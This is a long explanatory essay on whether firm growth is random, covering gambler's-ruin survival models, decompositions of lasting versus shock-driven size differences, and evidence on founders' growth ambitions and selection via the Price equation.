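Coad and colleagues simulated the model with values close to those in the bank's records: μ = −0.1, σ = 0.9 and a median start-up with yearly sales of about £38,000. Their main threshold corresponds to sales of about £1,100. For firms with the same growth prospects, the formula then gives a chance of closing within ten years of 32% for the median start-up, 76% for one with a tenth of its sales, and 8% for one with ten times its sales.

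In reality, more than 80% of new businesses close within ten years. For the median start-up to have an 80% chance of closing, the threshold would need to be about £14,000 in yearly sales instead of £1,100. A threshold that high is plausible if owners quit long before their money runs out, for instance to take a paid job. Closure would then depend on the owner's alternatives as well as on luck and resources. Coad and colleagues recognize this possibility and allow for a threshold above zero.

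The start-up data also depart from the simplest version of the model, in which two firms of equal size have equal chances of survival, whatever their histories. In the bank's records, growth several years earlier and even size at the start still affected survival after the researchers allowed for more recent size. Sales may be a poor measure of a firm's resources, the chips in the model. A firm that grew years ago may have savings that its current sales do not show, and an owner with a small business may be personally wealthy. Lasting differences in management could also explain the result.

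Coad and colleagues cite a finding from other data that, among new American firms with one to four employees, 26% of those that never added a worker survived six years, compared with 65% of those that added at least one. This comparison can exaggerate how much growth protects a firm. A firm that closed in its first few months had little time to hire, so some of the gap would exist even if hiring did nothing for survival.

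### Growth becomes harder to predict, survival slightly easier

If skill gradually becomes apparent, an older firm's growth should be easier to predict. *New Venture Survival and Growth* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 6,247 Barclays start-ups over six years, and the 2016 study used 6,579 over ten. Both used the bank's information on each business. In the later study, this included the founder's age, education and business experience, the advice the founder had sought, and the firm's legal form, industry and region. For each year, the researchers measured how well their variables explained which firms grew and which survived. They used a version of R², the share of variance explained, that also works for yes-or-no outcomes. It is zero if the variables are no help and one if they predict perfectly.

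Growth became harder to explain as the cohort aged, while survival became slightly easier to explain. Among firms that lasted all ten years, however, growth was about as hard to explain at the end as at the beginning. Growth in the full cohort therefore probably became harder to explain because the mix of firms changed. Weak firms heading for closure may have had more predictable growth, and they had dropped out by the later years.

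Survival also became easier to predict from size over time in a simulation of 50,000 firms with purely random growth, so the improvement among real firms is not evidence that skill becomes visible with time. In the simulation, lucky firms move far from the threshold for survival and are nearly safe, while others remain close to it, so size separates the two groups more clearly. In the six-year study of real firms, the trend had a blip in year five, which Coad and colleagues suspect was due to the recession that began in 2008.

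### Is the randomness an illusion?

Derbyshire and Garnsey (2014), in *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*, objected to equating entrepreneurship with gambling on the assumption that performance is random. They argued that researchers' methods can make growth appear random, and proposed complexity science, the study of systems whose parts interact and adapt, as a better approach. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2015) replied in *Are firm growth paths random?*, clarifying their theory and methods and adding some new evidence. In a further response with the same main title, Derbyshire and Garnsey (2015) returned to gambler's ruin and looked at growth over four years. Following firms for longer reveals many more that grow fast at some point than a single period does, but this would also happen if growth were random, since a gambler who plays more rounds is more likely to win at least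 once.

Derbyshire and Garnsey are right that a coin-toss pattern does not prove randomness. A standard example from complexity science starts with a number z between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

z(t+1) = 4 × z(t) × (1 − z(t)).

Starting from 0.3, the next values are approximately 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. For almost any starting value, all sequences of a given length of results above and below 0.5 are equally common in the long run, as with a fair coin, and the autocorrelation is zero. Yet each value determines the next. Sorting the values into high and low discards the information needed to find the rule, which is easy to see in a graph of each value against the one before.

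Van Witteloostuijn and Kolkman (2019), in *Is firm growth random?*, looked for hidden structure of this kind by comparing linear regression with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can pick up thresholds and interactions between variables. They used one to six years of demographic and financial history for each firm. Linear regression explained 5% to 6% of the variance in growth, and the random forest explained 16% to 23%, leaving more than three quarters unexplained. If the gain holds for firms outside the sample used to fit the model, some of what looked like noise was predictable from variables that researchers already had.

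Growth can therefore be unpredictable from the variables measured without being random. A founder's education and last year's sales might not predict it, while the order book might, or a decision that the owner has already made but told nobody about. But this possibility doesn't show that such predictors exist, and pointing to complexity doesn't make growth any more predictable. Until someone finds variables or rules that predict much better, chance remains a sensible benchmark for judging a successful firm's record.

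The objection to the gambling comparison partly misunderstands it, because Coad and colleagues do not claim that owners' efforts make no difference. If competitors all work hard and are about equally good, the differences between their results in a given year may be mostly luck. Levinthal also allowed for differences in competence. These would change the mean of a firm's shocks, and perhaps their variance, but the outcome would still be uncertain, as each round is for a gambler who wins 51% of the time.

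Selection can act on such a difference even when a firm's growth is nearly impossible to predict. In the coin-toss example, the growth-seeking start-ups, a tenth of all the firms, have a large advantage, but knowing which firms they are would explain only about 0.25% of the variance in yearly growth.

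## Lasting differences between firms that yearly growth rates hide

A trait that explains almost none of the variation in one year's growth can explain much of it over decades, because good and bad luck partly cancel out while a lasting advantage keeps adding up. Suppose each firm has its own permanent average growth rate, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.02 across firms. Each year also brings every firm an independent shock with a standard deviation of 0.20. The variance of growth in one year is then 0.02² + 0.20² = 0.0404. A firm's growth rates in two different years have only the permanent part in common, so their correlation is

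0.0004 / 0.0404 ≈ 0.01.

Over T years, the permanent part adds up to T times its yearly value, so its variance grows with T². The shocks are independent, so their variance grows only with T. The permanent part's share of the variance in accumulated growth is therefore

0.0004 × T² / (0.0004 × T² + 0.04 × T) = T / (T + 100).

This share is 1% after one year, 5% after five years and 20% after 25.

Annual data can easily miss such lasting differences. In a sample of 10,000 firms, chance typically moves the estimated autocorrelation by about 0.01 in either direction, and small recording errors would make it negative. The differences are easier to see over longer periods, since growth in one decade would correlate at 0.09 with growth in the next.

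### Firms that return to their own size

Lasting differences can even coexist with growth that tends to reverse. Suppose each firm has a target size, with logarithm m, and closes a tenth of its gap to the target each year while new shocks push it away:

ln S(t+1) − m = 0.9 × [ln S(t) − m] + ε(t).

Let D be the variance of the gap once it has settled down, and write φ for the yearly persistence of 0.9. Gaps one year apart then have covariance φD, and gaps two years apart φ²D. A firm's growth is the change in its gap, so

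variance of growth = D + D − 2φD = 2(1 − φ)D,

covariance of successive growth rates = φD − D − φ²D + φD = −(1 − φ)²D.

Dividing the second by the first gives an autocorrelation of −(1 − φ)/2 = −0.05. This happens to equal the median coefficient Coad found for French sales growth, so firms slowly returning to different targets could explain that figure as well as recording errors could.

The target m cancels out of the growth rate, so yearly growth rates don't depend on how much targets differ, but firms' sizes do. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation between firms' sizes 20 years apart is 0.60 when targets have a standard deviation of 0.50, and 0.12 when all firms have the same target. The autocorrelation of growth is −0.05 in both cases.

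The two calculations describe different advantages. A firm with a higher permanent growth rate pulls further ahead every year, whereas one with a higher target stops gaining once it reaches that target.

### Separating starting differences from later shocks

Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021), in *The Nature of Firm Growth*, looked for such differences in the sizes of American firms at different ages. They used a US Census Bureau database that covers nearly all private employers, and followed firms born between 1979 and 1993 from their first year (age 0) to age 19. They removed average differences between narrow industries and between birth years, so that each firm's employment was measured relative to firms in the same industry born in the same year.

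Their model divides the logarithm of employment at age a into four parts:

ln n(a) = u(a) + v(a) + w(a) + z(a), where

u(a) = ρu × u(a−1) + θ,

v(a) = ρv × v(a−1),

w(a) = ρw × w(a−1) + ε(a).

The first two parts are ex-ante differences. Each firm draws its θ and its initial values of u and v just before it starts, and these determine the path its size would follow without later shocks. The other two parts come from those shocks: the effects of each ε fade gradually, while z affects employment in one year only.

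The model allows two kinds of lasting advantage. If ρu is below 1, u approaches θ / (1 − ρu), the firm's lasting target. If ρu equals 1, the firm adds θ every year, so θ is a permanent growth rate.

Comparing firms' sizes many years apart helps to distinguish the ex-ante differences from later shocks. Shocks after a firm's first year cannot have affected its size in that year, so they contribute nothing to the covariance between its first-year size and its size at age 19. A first-year shock does contribute, but less as it fades. Only differences in firms' lasting targets keep contributing the same amount, so without them the covariance would eventually fall to zero.

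Among surviving firms, size in the first year has a correlation of 0.79 with size at age 1, 0.60 at age 5, 0.50 at age 10 and 0.41 at age 19, according to the covariances in the study's *Online Appendix to “The Nature of Firm Growth”*. The decline slows sharply, as expected if some initial differences fade and others last. The correlation between sizes nine years apart rises from 0.52 for ages 0 and 9 to 0.75 for ages 10 and 19, because by age 10 firms have accumulated shocks whose effects persist.

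The estimated targets have a standard deviation of 0.71, so a firm one standard deviation above average has a target about twice the typical one. Half of the effect of a persistent shock is gone after about 18 years. The model's typical error in matching the covariances tripled when Sterk and colleagues removed lasting targets, and rose sevenfold when they removed later shocks instead.

Ex-ante differences account for about 85% of the variance in log employment in the first year, 58% at five years, 47% at ten and 40% at twenty. An earlier draft, also titled *The Nature of Firm Growth* (Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk, 2019), puts the first-year share at more than 90% in its introduction but about 85% in its results. The parameter estimates in both versions support the lower figure. The published abstract attributes most of the differences between firms to ex-ante factors, but the estimates support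 this only for firms up to about eight years old.

These figures come from firms that lasted to age 19. Including firms that closed earlier barely changes them.

### How much depends on the model

The high shares for young firms mostly result from starting size. Shocks have had little time to affect a firm in its first year, so nearly any model would attribute most of its size to the start. The appendix compares the main model with others that treat later shocks differently. The table gives the share of variance that three of them attribute to ex-ante differences.

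| Assumption | Typical error in fit | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting targets, shocks that fade slowly (main model) | 0.012 | 58% | 40% | 35% |
| Lasting targets, permanent shocks | 0.019 | 63% | 29% | 11% |
| No lasting targets, starting differences that fade like shocks | 0.037 | 58% | 22% | 4% |

The three models give similar shares at five years, even though one of them has no lasting differences between firms. Their figures differ for the distant future, and those at 50 years are extrapolated from 20 years of data. The main model fits best, which supports lasting targets but does not prove that its description of shocks is right.

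A fourth model, in which the typical size of shocks can vary with a firm's age, fits better still, but it has 27 parameters instead of eight. The appendix gives its ex-ante share at five years as only 18%, which is probably a mistake because it contradicts the model's own estimates. The lasting differences in this model have a variance of 0.44, and the total variance of log employment at age 5 is 0.98, so the share must be at least 45%. The same calculation gives about 35% at twenty years, compared with 22% in the appendix. The model is therefore closer to the main result than the appendix's figures suggest.

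The share at twenty years also varies by industry, from 32% in information businesses to 57% in hotels and restaurants, perhaps because a restaurant's premises limit how many people it can employ.

A more basic limitation is that the records do not show when a difference arose. The model separates an initial condition from an early shock by how quickly each fades. The Census Bureau counts employees in the week of March 12, so one new firm might first be counted two weeks after it opened and another eleven months after. The first firm would look temporarily small for its target, and the model could classify this difference in timing as an ex-ante difference.

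### What counts as a starting difference

"Ex-ante" differences are those present when a firm starts, whatever their cause. Two software companies in the same narrow industry could differ from the start because one has a better product, richer investors, a larger home market or a more experienced founder. A founder's wish to build a large company is another possible cause, but the employment records contain no information about motives.

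*The Origins of Top Firms* (Kochen and Guntin, 2025) compares the largest 1% of Spanish firms at age 20 with the other firms that survived to that age. The largest firms were nearly 11 times as likely to have foreign owners and almost three times as likely to have owners with several businesses. A new subsidiary of a multinational can start with its parent's money and customers, whether or not its local managers seek growth.

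Kochen and Guntin also found that these top firms had started about eight times larger than the others and then grown about six times as much. They consider this consistent with ex-ante differences in both starting size and growth. But selecting firms by their final size would create a similar pattern even if growth were random. Suppose the logarithms of starting size and of growth over 20 years are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% at the end would typically have started 6.7 times larger than the other firms and grown 6.7 times as much. The comparison therefore cannot show that the top firms had better growth prospects from the start.

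The effects of later shocks can also depend on traits that a firm already had. *Macro Shocks and Firm-Level Response Heterogeneity*, a study listed by the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research, measured companies' exposure to large economic shocks from stock returns and the business risks in their earlier annual reports. These exposures explain most of the extra variation in revenue growth after major shocks. If an epidemic helps a delivery company and hurts a cinema chain, the model of Sterk and colleagues would count the effects as later shocks, even though the companies' existing businesses determined which one gained. The ex-ante share therefore leaves out some of the influence of lasting traits.

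### Different kinds of lasting difference

More recent research suggests that firms may differ permanently in more than their targets. Amundsen and Poschke (2026), in *Top productivity dynamics*, studied productivity, the amount a firm produces from given inputs, among about 70,000 Canadian and 116,000 European firms. They found that 18% of the Canadian firms in the top 1% by productivity were still there 12 years later. Almost none would have remained if every firm's productivity had followed a process with the same target and persistence.

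Three types of firm, inferred from the data rather than observed, fit these histories well. About 60% of firms are regular, with a yearly persistence of 0.79. Another 14% are volatile, with much larger shocks and a persistence of only 0.30, so their productivity swings widely but soon returns to its usual level. The remaining 26% have a persistence of 0.93 and a long-run average productivity about 23% above that of regular firms. Volatile firms also reach the top, but they usually fall back quickly.

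Amundsen and Poschke found that adding a separate lasting level for each firm did not improve the fit. This seems to conflict with the individual employment targets of Sterk and colleagues, but Amundsen and Poschke were fitting productivity, mainly near the top, and a firm can stay productive without hiring many people. Their results are better evidence that firms differ in volatility and persistence than that employment targets don't exist. Firm types don't fully account for heavy tails, because shocks within each type still have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

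Lasting differences may also have changed over time. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found that the spread in sales among Swedish firms widened. The firm at the 75th percentile had 7.4 times the sales of the firm at the 25th in 1997 and 12.2 times in 2017. Differences among firms of the same age account for 89% of the increase in spread between 2002 and 2017. The spread widened among older firms but not among new ones.

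Kondziella attributes this to permanent differences in productivity, with more productive firms expanding faster and pulling further ahead as they age. He acknowledges that larger shocks later on could produce the same pattern, but prefers permanent differences because of the evidence from Sterk and colleagues. The Swedish data are therefore not independent support for that evidence.

They also fit the American estimates poorly in one respect. In those estimates, firms with high targets are already large when they start, so a wider spread of targets should have made new firms more unequal too. Permanent differences in growth rates would fit the Swedish pattern better, since they affect size very little at first and more each year.

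### Why growth still looks random

In the American records, differences between firms last even though yearly growth appears random. Surviving firms' sizes at ages 0 and 19 have a correlation of 0.41. Between ages 10 and 12, the same firms' growth in one year has a correlation of about −0.27 with growth in the next, which on its own could suggest that firms have no lasting advantages. In the fitted model, this negative correlation comes almost entirely from fluctuations that last a single year and leave a firm's target unchanged.

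Lasting targets have little effect on yearly growth because most firms soon get close to them. The estimated parameters imply that ex-ante differences explain 47% of the variance in size at age 10, but only about 0.1% of the variance in growth over the following year. But they explain about a third of the variance in growth between the first year and the second.

With the same parameters, ex-ante differences account for about 37% of the variance in growth between age 0 and age 19. Nearly all of this comes from firms that start above or below their targets and then move toward them. High targets themselves add little growth. A firm whose target is 0.71 above average in log size starts about 0.55 above average and gains only about 0.15 more by age 19, less than 0.01 a year. This pattern would fit a founder who plans a big business from the first day better than one who keeps pushing a small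 business to expand.

The estimate of ρu, 0.22, is also far from the value of 1 that would make θ a permanent growth rate. But the model has only one θ per firm, so it cannot detect small permanent differences in growth rates alongside the differences in targets. If permanent growth rates had a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the first calculation, they would add 0.14 to the variance of log size at age 19, when the total variance is 1.27. The model could easily fit that extra 0.14 as shocks that fade slowly.

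## Does wanting to grow make firms grow?

Sales and employment records show that differences between firms last for decades, but not whether any of the firms wanted to grow. In the 1950s and 1960s, some economists argued that salaried managers put growth ahead of profit because their pay, power and standing depend on the company's size as well as its profit. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that such managers maximize sales as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders, and he later extended the idea to growth in sales. In 1964 Robin Marris explained how the threat of takeover limits these managers. If a company gives up too much profit for growth, its shares become cheap, and a buyer can take it over and replace its managers.

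A simplified version of Marris's argument shows how much extra growth managers can get away with. Let g be the company's yearly growth and p(g) its profit per dollar of capital, which falls as g rises because hasty expansion means worse projects. Expansion uses up g of that profit, and shareholders receive the rest. If this continues forever and investors discount future income at a rate d, each dollar of capital is worth

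v(g) = [p(g) − g] / (d − g).

Suppose d is 0.10 and p(g) is 0.151 − 10g². The company's value peaks at 1.60 per dollar of capital when it grows by 0.03 a year. Growth of 0.05 a year lowers its value by 5%, to 1.52, but growth of 0.07 lowers it by a third, to 1.07. Because value changes little near its peak, managers can get some extra growth with almost no loss to shareholders before a takeover becomes a serious threat.

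Penrose saw a different limit on growth in the time new managers need to learn how a firm works and how to work with one another. A firm that expands faster than it can train them becomes less efficient. Once an expansion is complete, the managers have time to spare, which gives them a reason to start another. She also saw less conflict between growth and profit than Baumol and Marris did, because she thought managers want profits mainly to reinvest them.

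These theories predict that growth-seekers with enough capable managers will expand faster than similar firms, and Marris's also predicts that this growth may come at shareholders' expense. Among listed US manufacturers, large companies do not grow faster on average than small ones, but size is a poor guide to what managers want, and asking them is more direct.

### Asking managers first and measuring growth later

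Wiklund and Shepherd (2003), in *Aspiring for, and Achieving Growth*, followed a large sample of small firms over time and found that managers who aspired to expand did achieve more growth. The link was stronger among managers with more education and experience, and in fast-changing markets. Statistically, this means that the effect of aspirations depends on another variable:

growth = a + b × aspiration + c × education + k × aspiration × education + error.

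The effect of one more unit of aspiration on growth is b + k × education. If b and k were both 0.02, and education were measured in standard deviations from the average, one more unit of aspiration would add 0.04 to growth for a manager one standard deviation above average in education and nothing for a manager one standard deviation below. This fits Penrose's view that a firm needs capable managers to expand. But many small firms belong to the people who run them, so the finding doesn't test whether salaried managers pursue growth at shareholders' expense.

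Managers may also want growth because their firms have been growing. Delmar and Wiklund (2008), in *The Effect of Small Business Managers’ Growth Motivation on Firm Growth*, tried to separate cause from effect using telephone interviews with two samples of Swedish managers. They used cross-lagged regression, which in its simplest form estimates two equations from measurements at two times:

G(2) = a₁ + b₁ × G(1) + c₁ × M(1) + e₁,

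M(2) = a₂ + b₂ × M(1) + c₂ × G(1) + e₂.

G is growth and M is motivation. The coefficient c₁ measures whether firms with more motivated managers later grow more than other firms with the same past growth, c₂ measures whether growth changes motivation, and b₂ measures how much motivation carries over from one period to the next. Delmar and Wiklund found that motivation predicts employment growth, but found only partial evidence that it predicts sales growth. This may be because managers have more control over hiring than over sales, which depend on customers. If so, some ambitious managers hire people without selling more, which they cannot keep up for long.

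A press summary, *Motivation of small business managers affects firm growth* (2008), describes motivation as partly a result of past performance but relatively stable over time. By contrast, *The Positive Effect of Motivation and International Orientation on SME Growth*, a study of small and medium-sized firms, finds that motivation seems independent of past performance but strongly affects revenue growth.

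Even if growth raises motivation, this can hardly explain why motivation predicts later growth, because growth persists so little. Suppose past growth has a correlation of 0.3 with motivation and 0.1 with later growth. If motivation had no effect of its own, its correlation with later growth would be only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Foresight is a more serious problem. A manager who expects a large order may tell an interviewer that she wants to expand, and the growth from that order would then appear in a cross-lagged regression as an effect of her motivation.

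A statistically significant effect of motivation can still be small. McKelvie, Brattström and Wennberg (2017), in *How young firms achieve growth*, studied 282 Swedish firms. In a sample that size, a correlation of 0.12 is significant by the usual standard, though motivation would explain only 1.4% of the variance in growth. If annual growth had a standard deviation of 0.30, this correlation would mean that a firm whose manager was one standard deviation more motivated than average grew faster by 0.036 a year. If the motivation lasted, after 20 years the firm would be twice as large as it would have been with a manager of average motivation.

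Surveys of a few hundred firms would usually miss a smaller effect. If one standard deviation of motivation added 0.02 to annual growth, researchers would need about 1,800 firms for an 80% chance of detecting it in a single year's growth, or about 600 firms if they measured growth over three years and growth were independent from year to year. Small surveys that detect such an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only unusually high estimates reach significance.

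McKelvie and colleagues also found that growth-oriented firms in their sample grew partly through informal innovation and new product launches, but not through formal research and development. Because new products can fail, growth-seeking firms could have more volatile growth as well as faster growth.

### Most founders want to stay small

Surveys of existing firms leave out founders whose businesses never got going. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) uses an American survey that reached people while they were still setting up. The survey screened 31,845 people in 2005, identified 1,214 who were starting a business, and interviewed them once a year from 2006 to 2010. Interviewers asked these founders whether they wanted the business to be "as large as possible" or a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees.

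| | All founders | Had revenue in 2006 | Still had revenue in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of founders | 1,214 | 602 | 162 |
| Wanted the business to be as large as possible | 24.3% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| Median number of employees expected after five years | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Number expected by the most optimistic tenth | 29 or more | 24 or more | 25 or more |

All the answers in the table date from 2006. About three quarters of the founders chose to stay small, so the disposition varies a great deal, as selection requires. Founders could give two reasons for starting a business. Half gave non-monetary reasons, such as being their own boss, about 41% mentioned a business idea or a new product, and 34% wanted income. Founders with an idea were 8.3 percentage points more likely to want a large business than those with non-monetary reasons. The most optimistic tenth of founders with an idea expected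 at least 40 employees after five years, compared with at least 15 for the most optimistic tenth of those with non-monetary reasons.

Whether ambition affected growth is less clear. Hurst and Pugsley state in their introduction that founders without an innovative motive were less likely to grow in the following years. But their detailed results show no statistically significant difference in size by 2010, because nearly all the surviving businesses had at most one employee. The sample is also too small to rule out a useful advantage. About 61 of the 162 survivors had mentioned an idea. If the logarithm of size had a standard deviation of 1, their businesses would have to average about 0.3 larger in log size than the rest for the difference to be statistically significant, or 0.08 a year for four years.

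Ambition did not clearly affect survival either. The percentages in the table imply that about 16% of the founders who wanted a large business still had revenue in 2010, compared with about 13% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Founders with non-monetary reasons survived about as often as those with an idea, and more often in some of Hurst and Pugsley's comparisons. An owner who enjoys the work may keep a barely profitable shop open when a more ambitious one would close it and try something else. If so, contented owners' firms last longer, and growth-seekers have to expand faster to make up for closing more often.

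Comparisons limited to surviving firms can hide the effect of closures. Suppose 100 growth-seekers and 100 other firms start with ten employees each. Half of the growth-seekers close and the rest double in size, while 90 of the other firms survive and grow by 10%. The surviving growth-seekers have grown by 100%, ten times the rate of the other survivors, but as a group the growth-seekers still employ 1,000 people, the same as at the start. The other group employs 990, so the growth-seekers' share of employment has hardly changed.

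A founder's industry can also explain why the founder has modest ambitions and a small firm. About two thirds of American firms with fewer than 20 employees are in 40 narrow industries, such as dentistry, plumbing and hairdressing, where adding a chair or van may not lower average costs much. A dentist who expects to employ four people may simply know how big dental practices usually are. But these industries also contain large firms, as the economist John Haltiwanger stressed in his comment on the paper. In retail trade, a relatively small number of firms created almost all of the new jobs.

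Founders choose their industries, too. *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2016) presents a later model in which people who value the non-monetary benefits of running a business tend to choose an industry that works well at a small scale. A regression that compares founders only within industries would then remove part of the effect of ambition, while one that ignores industry would include some of the industry's effect in its estimate of the effect of ambition.

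### What choices at founding reveal

Some choices founders make when they register a business cost money, unlike telling an interviewer about a grand plan. *The State of American Entrepreneurship* (Guzman and Stern, 2020) used such choices to predict which new firms would succeed, drawing on business registries from 32 US states for 1988 to 2014. The data covered almost 28 million registrations, according to SciTechDaily. A firm counted as successful if it went public or was acquired within six years.

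According to the estimates in Guzman and Stern's appendix, firms registered in Delaware were about 18 times as likely to succeed as otherwise similar firms. Corporations were about three times as likely to succeed as other legal forms, firms with a trademark were about four times as likely as those without, and firms named after their founder were 0.3 times as likely as other firms. Combinations of traits predict larger differences. *The Startup Cartography Project*, which uses the same approach, estimates that a Delaware corporation that applies for a patent in its first year is 84 times as likely to grow as a partnership or limited liability company registered in its home state.

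Where a founder incorporates a firm and what she names it plausibly reveal her ambition. Outside investors know Delaware's corporate law well, but a firm that operates elsewhere has to pay fees in two states to incorporate there. A plumber who wants to work alone has no reason to pay the extra fees. A founder who names the firm after herself may plan to keep running it herself.

The same choices may instead reflect quality, Guzman and Stern's term for the chance of success they estimate. A firm needs an invention to apply for a patent, and investors who have found a promising team may insist, before the firm registers, that it incorporate in Delaware. Two founders could be equally eager to build a large company while only the one with the better technology has anything to patent.

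*Passive Versus Active Growth* (Catalini, Guzman and Stern, 2019) came closer to separating growth-seeking from luck. It contrasted passive learning, in which founders discover how good their business is by running it, with a deliberate orientation toward growth from the start. In registration data from 34 states for 1995 to 2004, firms that registered in Delaware or obtained a patent or trademark were far more likely to achieve significant growth, and more likely to receive early venture capital. This counts against pure passive learning, because founders' early choices should predict little if they learned everything after opening. But founders who already knew they had a good product would make the same choices as founders who were merely determined.

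The definition of success also favors a particular kind of growth-seeker. A family firm that hires 5,000 people but never sells a share counts as a failure, while a 20-person laboratory bought by a drug company counts as a success.

Even with these data, it is hard to predict which firms will succeed. Money and Banking's *Understanding Business Dynamism* reports that only about one firm in 3,500 succeeded in an earlier sample from 15 states. Even at 84 times that rate, about 98% of the most promising firms would not succeed. The method is much better at identifying a group that will contain most of the successes. *Nowcasting and Placecasting Entrepreneurial Quality and Performance* tested the model on Massachusetts firms that were not used to fit it and found that more than 75% of the successes came from the 5% of firms with the highest predicted quality.

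### Giving money to people who want to grow

Experiments can separate causes that registries and surveys cannot. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, studied a national business plan competition in Nigeria that attracted almost 24,000 entrants. The organizers chose some of the winners at random from the semi-finalists and gave them US$34 million in grants, or about $50,000 each. The study covered 3,139 entrepreneurs between 2011 and 2015.

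Over five years, winning led more people to start a business, kept more businesses open, and raised sales, profits and employment. The share of firms with at least ten workers rose by more than 20 percentage points, which is a large effect because almost all firms in developing countries have fewer than ten. This share is also less sensitive to a few extreme firms than average employment is.

Everyone who entered the lottery had applied for help to start or expand a business, and random assignment made the winners and losers about equally ambitious on average. The difference in their results therefore shows what $50,000 does for people who already want to grow. Wanting to grow was not enough, since the losers wanted it about as much and achieved less. The experiment doesn't show what the money would have done for business owners who had no wish to expand.

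Comparing the effect of grants on more and less ambitious winners would not show whether ambition itself makes firms grow, because ambitious people may also be more able or have richer families. Trials of business training have a similar limit, since bookkeeping lessons change what owners can do regardless of whether they want to grow. A trial that randomly encouraged some owners to set larger goals would come closer to changing the motive, though it might also change their confidence and effort.

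*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) tested whether anyone could have picked the best entrants in advance. The judges' scores for the business plans were uncorrelated with survival, employment, sales and profits three years later. The entrepreneur's gender, age, ability and line of business predicted outcomes to some extent, but machine learning did not noticeably improve the predictions, and every method predicted poorly. A World Bank summary adds that a Raven test, which measures reasoning with abstract patterns, often did as well on its own as the full models.

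This seems to conflict with the American registry studies, in which a few facts about a new firm predict a great deal, but those studies cover a wider range of firms. They compare software companies with hairdressers, whereas the judges scored only people who had submitted a business plan. Narrowing the range weakens correlations. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with later success among all possible entrants, the correlation would be only about 0.13 within the highest-scoring tenth. Ambition may therefore strongly influence who attempts to build a large firm but have little effect on which of those attempts succeed.

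### Does the motive outlast the manager?

Delmar and Wiklund's evidence that motivation is fairly stable comes from asking managers, but selection on firms needs a disposition that stays with the firm. Suppose a growth-seeking leader adds 0.02 a year to a firm's growth, the firm changes leaders with a probability of 5% each year, and successors are no more ambitious than average. The expected advantage shrinks by 5% a year, so its total over all future years is

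0.02 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40.

The firm would end up about 49% larger than with an average leader throughout. At a turnover rate of 10% a year, the total is 0.20, and the firm ends up 22% larger. This limit would not apply to a disposition that survived every change of leader.

Successors are unlikely to be average in ambition, however. An ambitious founder may choose a similar person to take over, or a board may hire a cautious one after a failed expansion. *On the interaction between growth intentions, resource acquisition and growth* (2003), a study of new technology firms, found that some that initially had little interest in growth may still grow after new owners give them access to resources. It relies on case studies and a survey taken at one time, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

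Such changes of ownership weaken the measured link between a founder's motivation and the firm's later growth, because a firm whose founder wanted to stay small ends up among the fast growers. They also suggest that the lasting drive to grow may sometimes belong to the investors. A company that buys small firms and pushes them to expand can spread this drive to firms whose founders never wanted to grow, and it can outlast any one manager as long as the owners stay the same.

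## When selection can favor growth-seeking despite noise

Selection among firms does not require anyone to know what works. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are on that road. An observer might think they chose wisely, but they were lucky. If the gasoline moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveler has changed course. Similarly, firms that make profits survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they do.

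A firm passes Alchian's test if it makes a profit against its actual competitors, even if it could have made a larger one. Growth-seeking could therefore spread without being the best policy, as long as it does better than other firms' policies. But selection can only act on policies that firms try, so how common a policy becomes depends both on how often firms first adopt it and on how well it then does.

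A policy must also last for selection to favor it. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, named him as a forerunner and built models of firms that follow routines, or settled ways of doing things. In AcaWiki's summary of the book, routines act as the genes of firms. A retailer's rule of putting all its profit into new branches is a growth-seeking routine that could outlast the founder who introduced it.

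### The Price equation

The biologist George Price found a general way to separate selection from other causes of change in a trait. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, apply his equation to firms. It compares two censuses of the same population and uses these quantities for each firm i:

- s_i is the firm's share of the total size of all firms in the first census, and s′_i is its share in the second.
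- z_i is the strength of the trait in the first census, and z′_i is its strength in the second. For growth-seeking, let z run from 0 (none) to 1 (full strength).
- ω_i is the firm's relative fitness, the factor by which its size changed divided by the factor for the whole population. It equals s′_i / s_i.

The average strength of the trait, weighted by firm size, is z̄ = Σ s_i z_i, where Σ means the sum over all firms. Adding and subtracting Σ s′_i z_i splits the change in this average into two parts:

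Δz̄ = Σ s′_i z′_i − Σ s_i z_i = Σ (s′_i − s_i) z_i + Σ s′_i (z′_i − z_i).

The first part is the size-weighted covariance between relative fitness and the trait, and the second is an average of the changes within firms. This gives the usual form of the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ω Δz).

The covariance is the selection effect, which is positive when firms with more of the trait gain share. The other term covers any change in the trait within a firm, whether from a new manager, a lesson from a failed expansion or a forgotten routine. A spin-off counts as part of its parent. New firms without a parent are not in the first census, so Andersen and Holm add separate terms for entry and exit.

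Consider a hypothetical economy in which growth-seekers (z = 1) and other firms (z = 0) each start with half of total size. Growth-seekers' log size rises by 0.02 a year more on average, and every firm has independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.20. The shocks have the same expected effect on both groups' totals, so they cancel out of the comparison. Growth-seekers' relative fitness is then about 1.01 and the others' about 0.99. The selection effect in the first year is

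0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.01) × (−0.5) = 0.005.

Growth-seekers' share of total size therefore rises from 50% to 50.5%.

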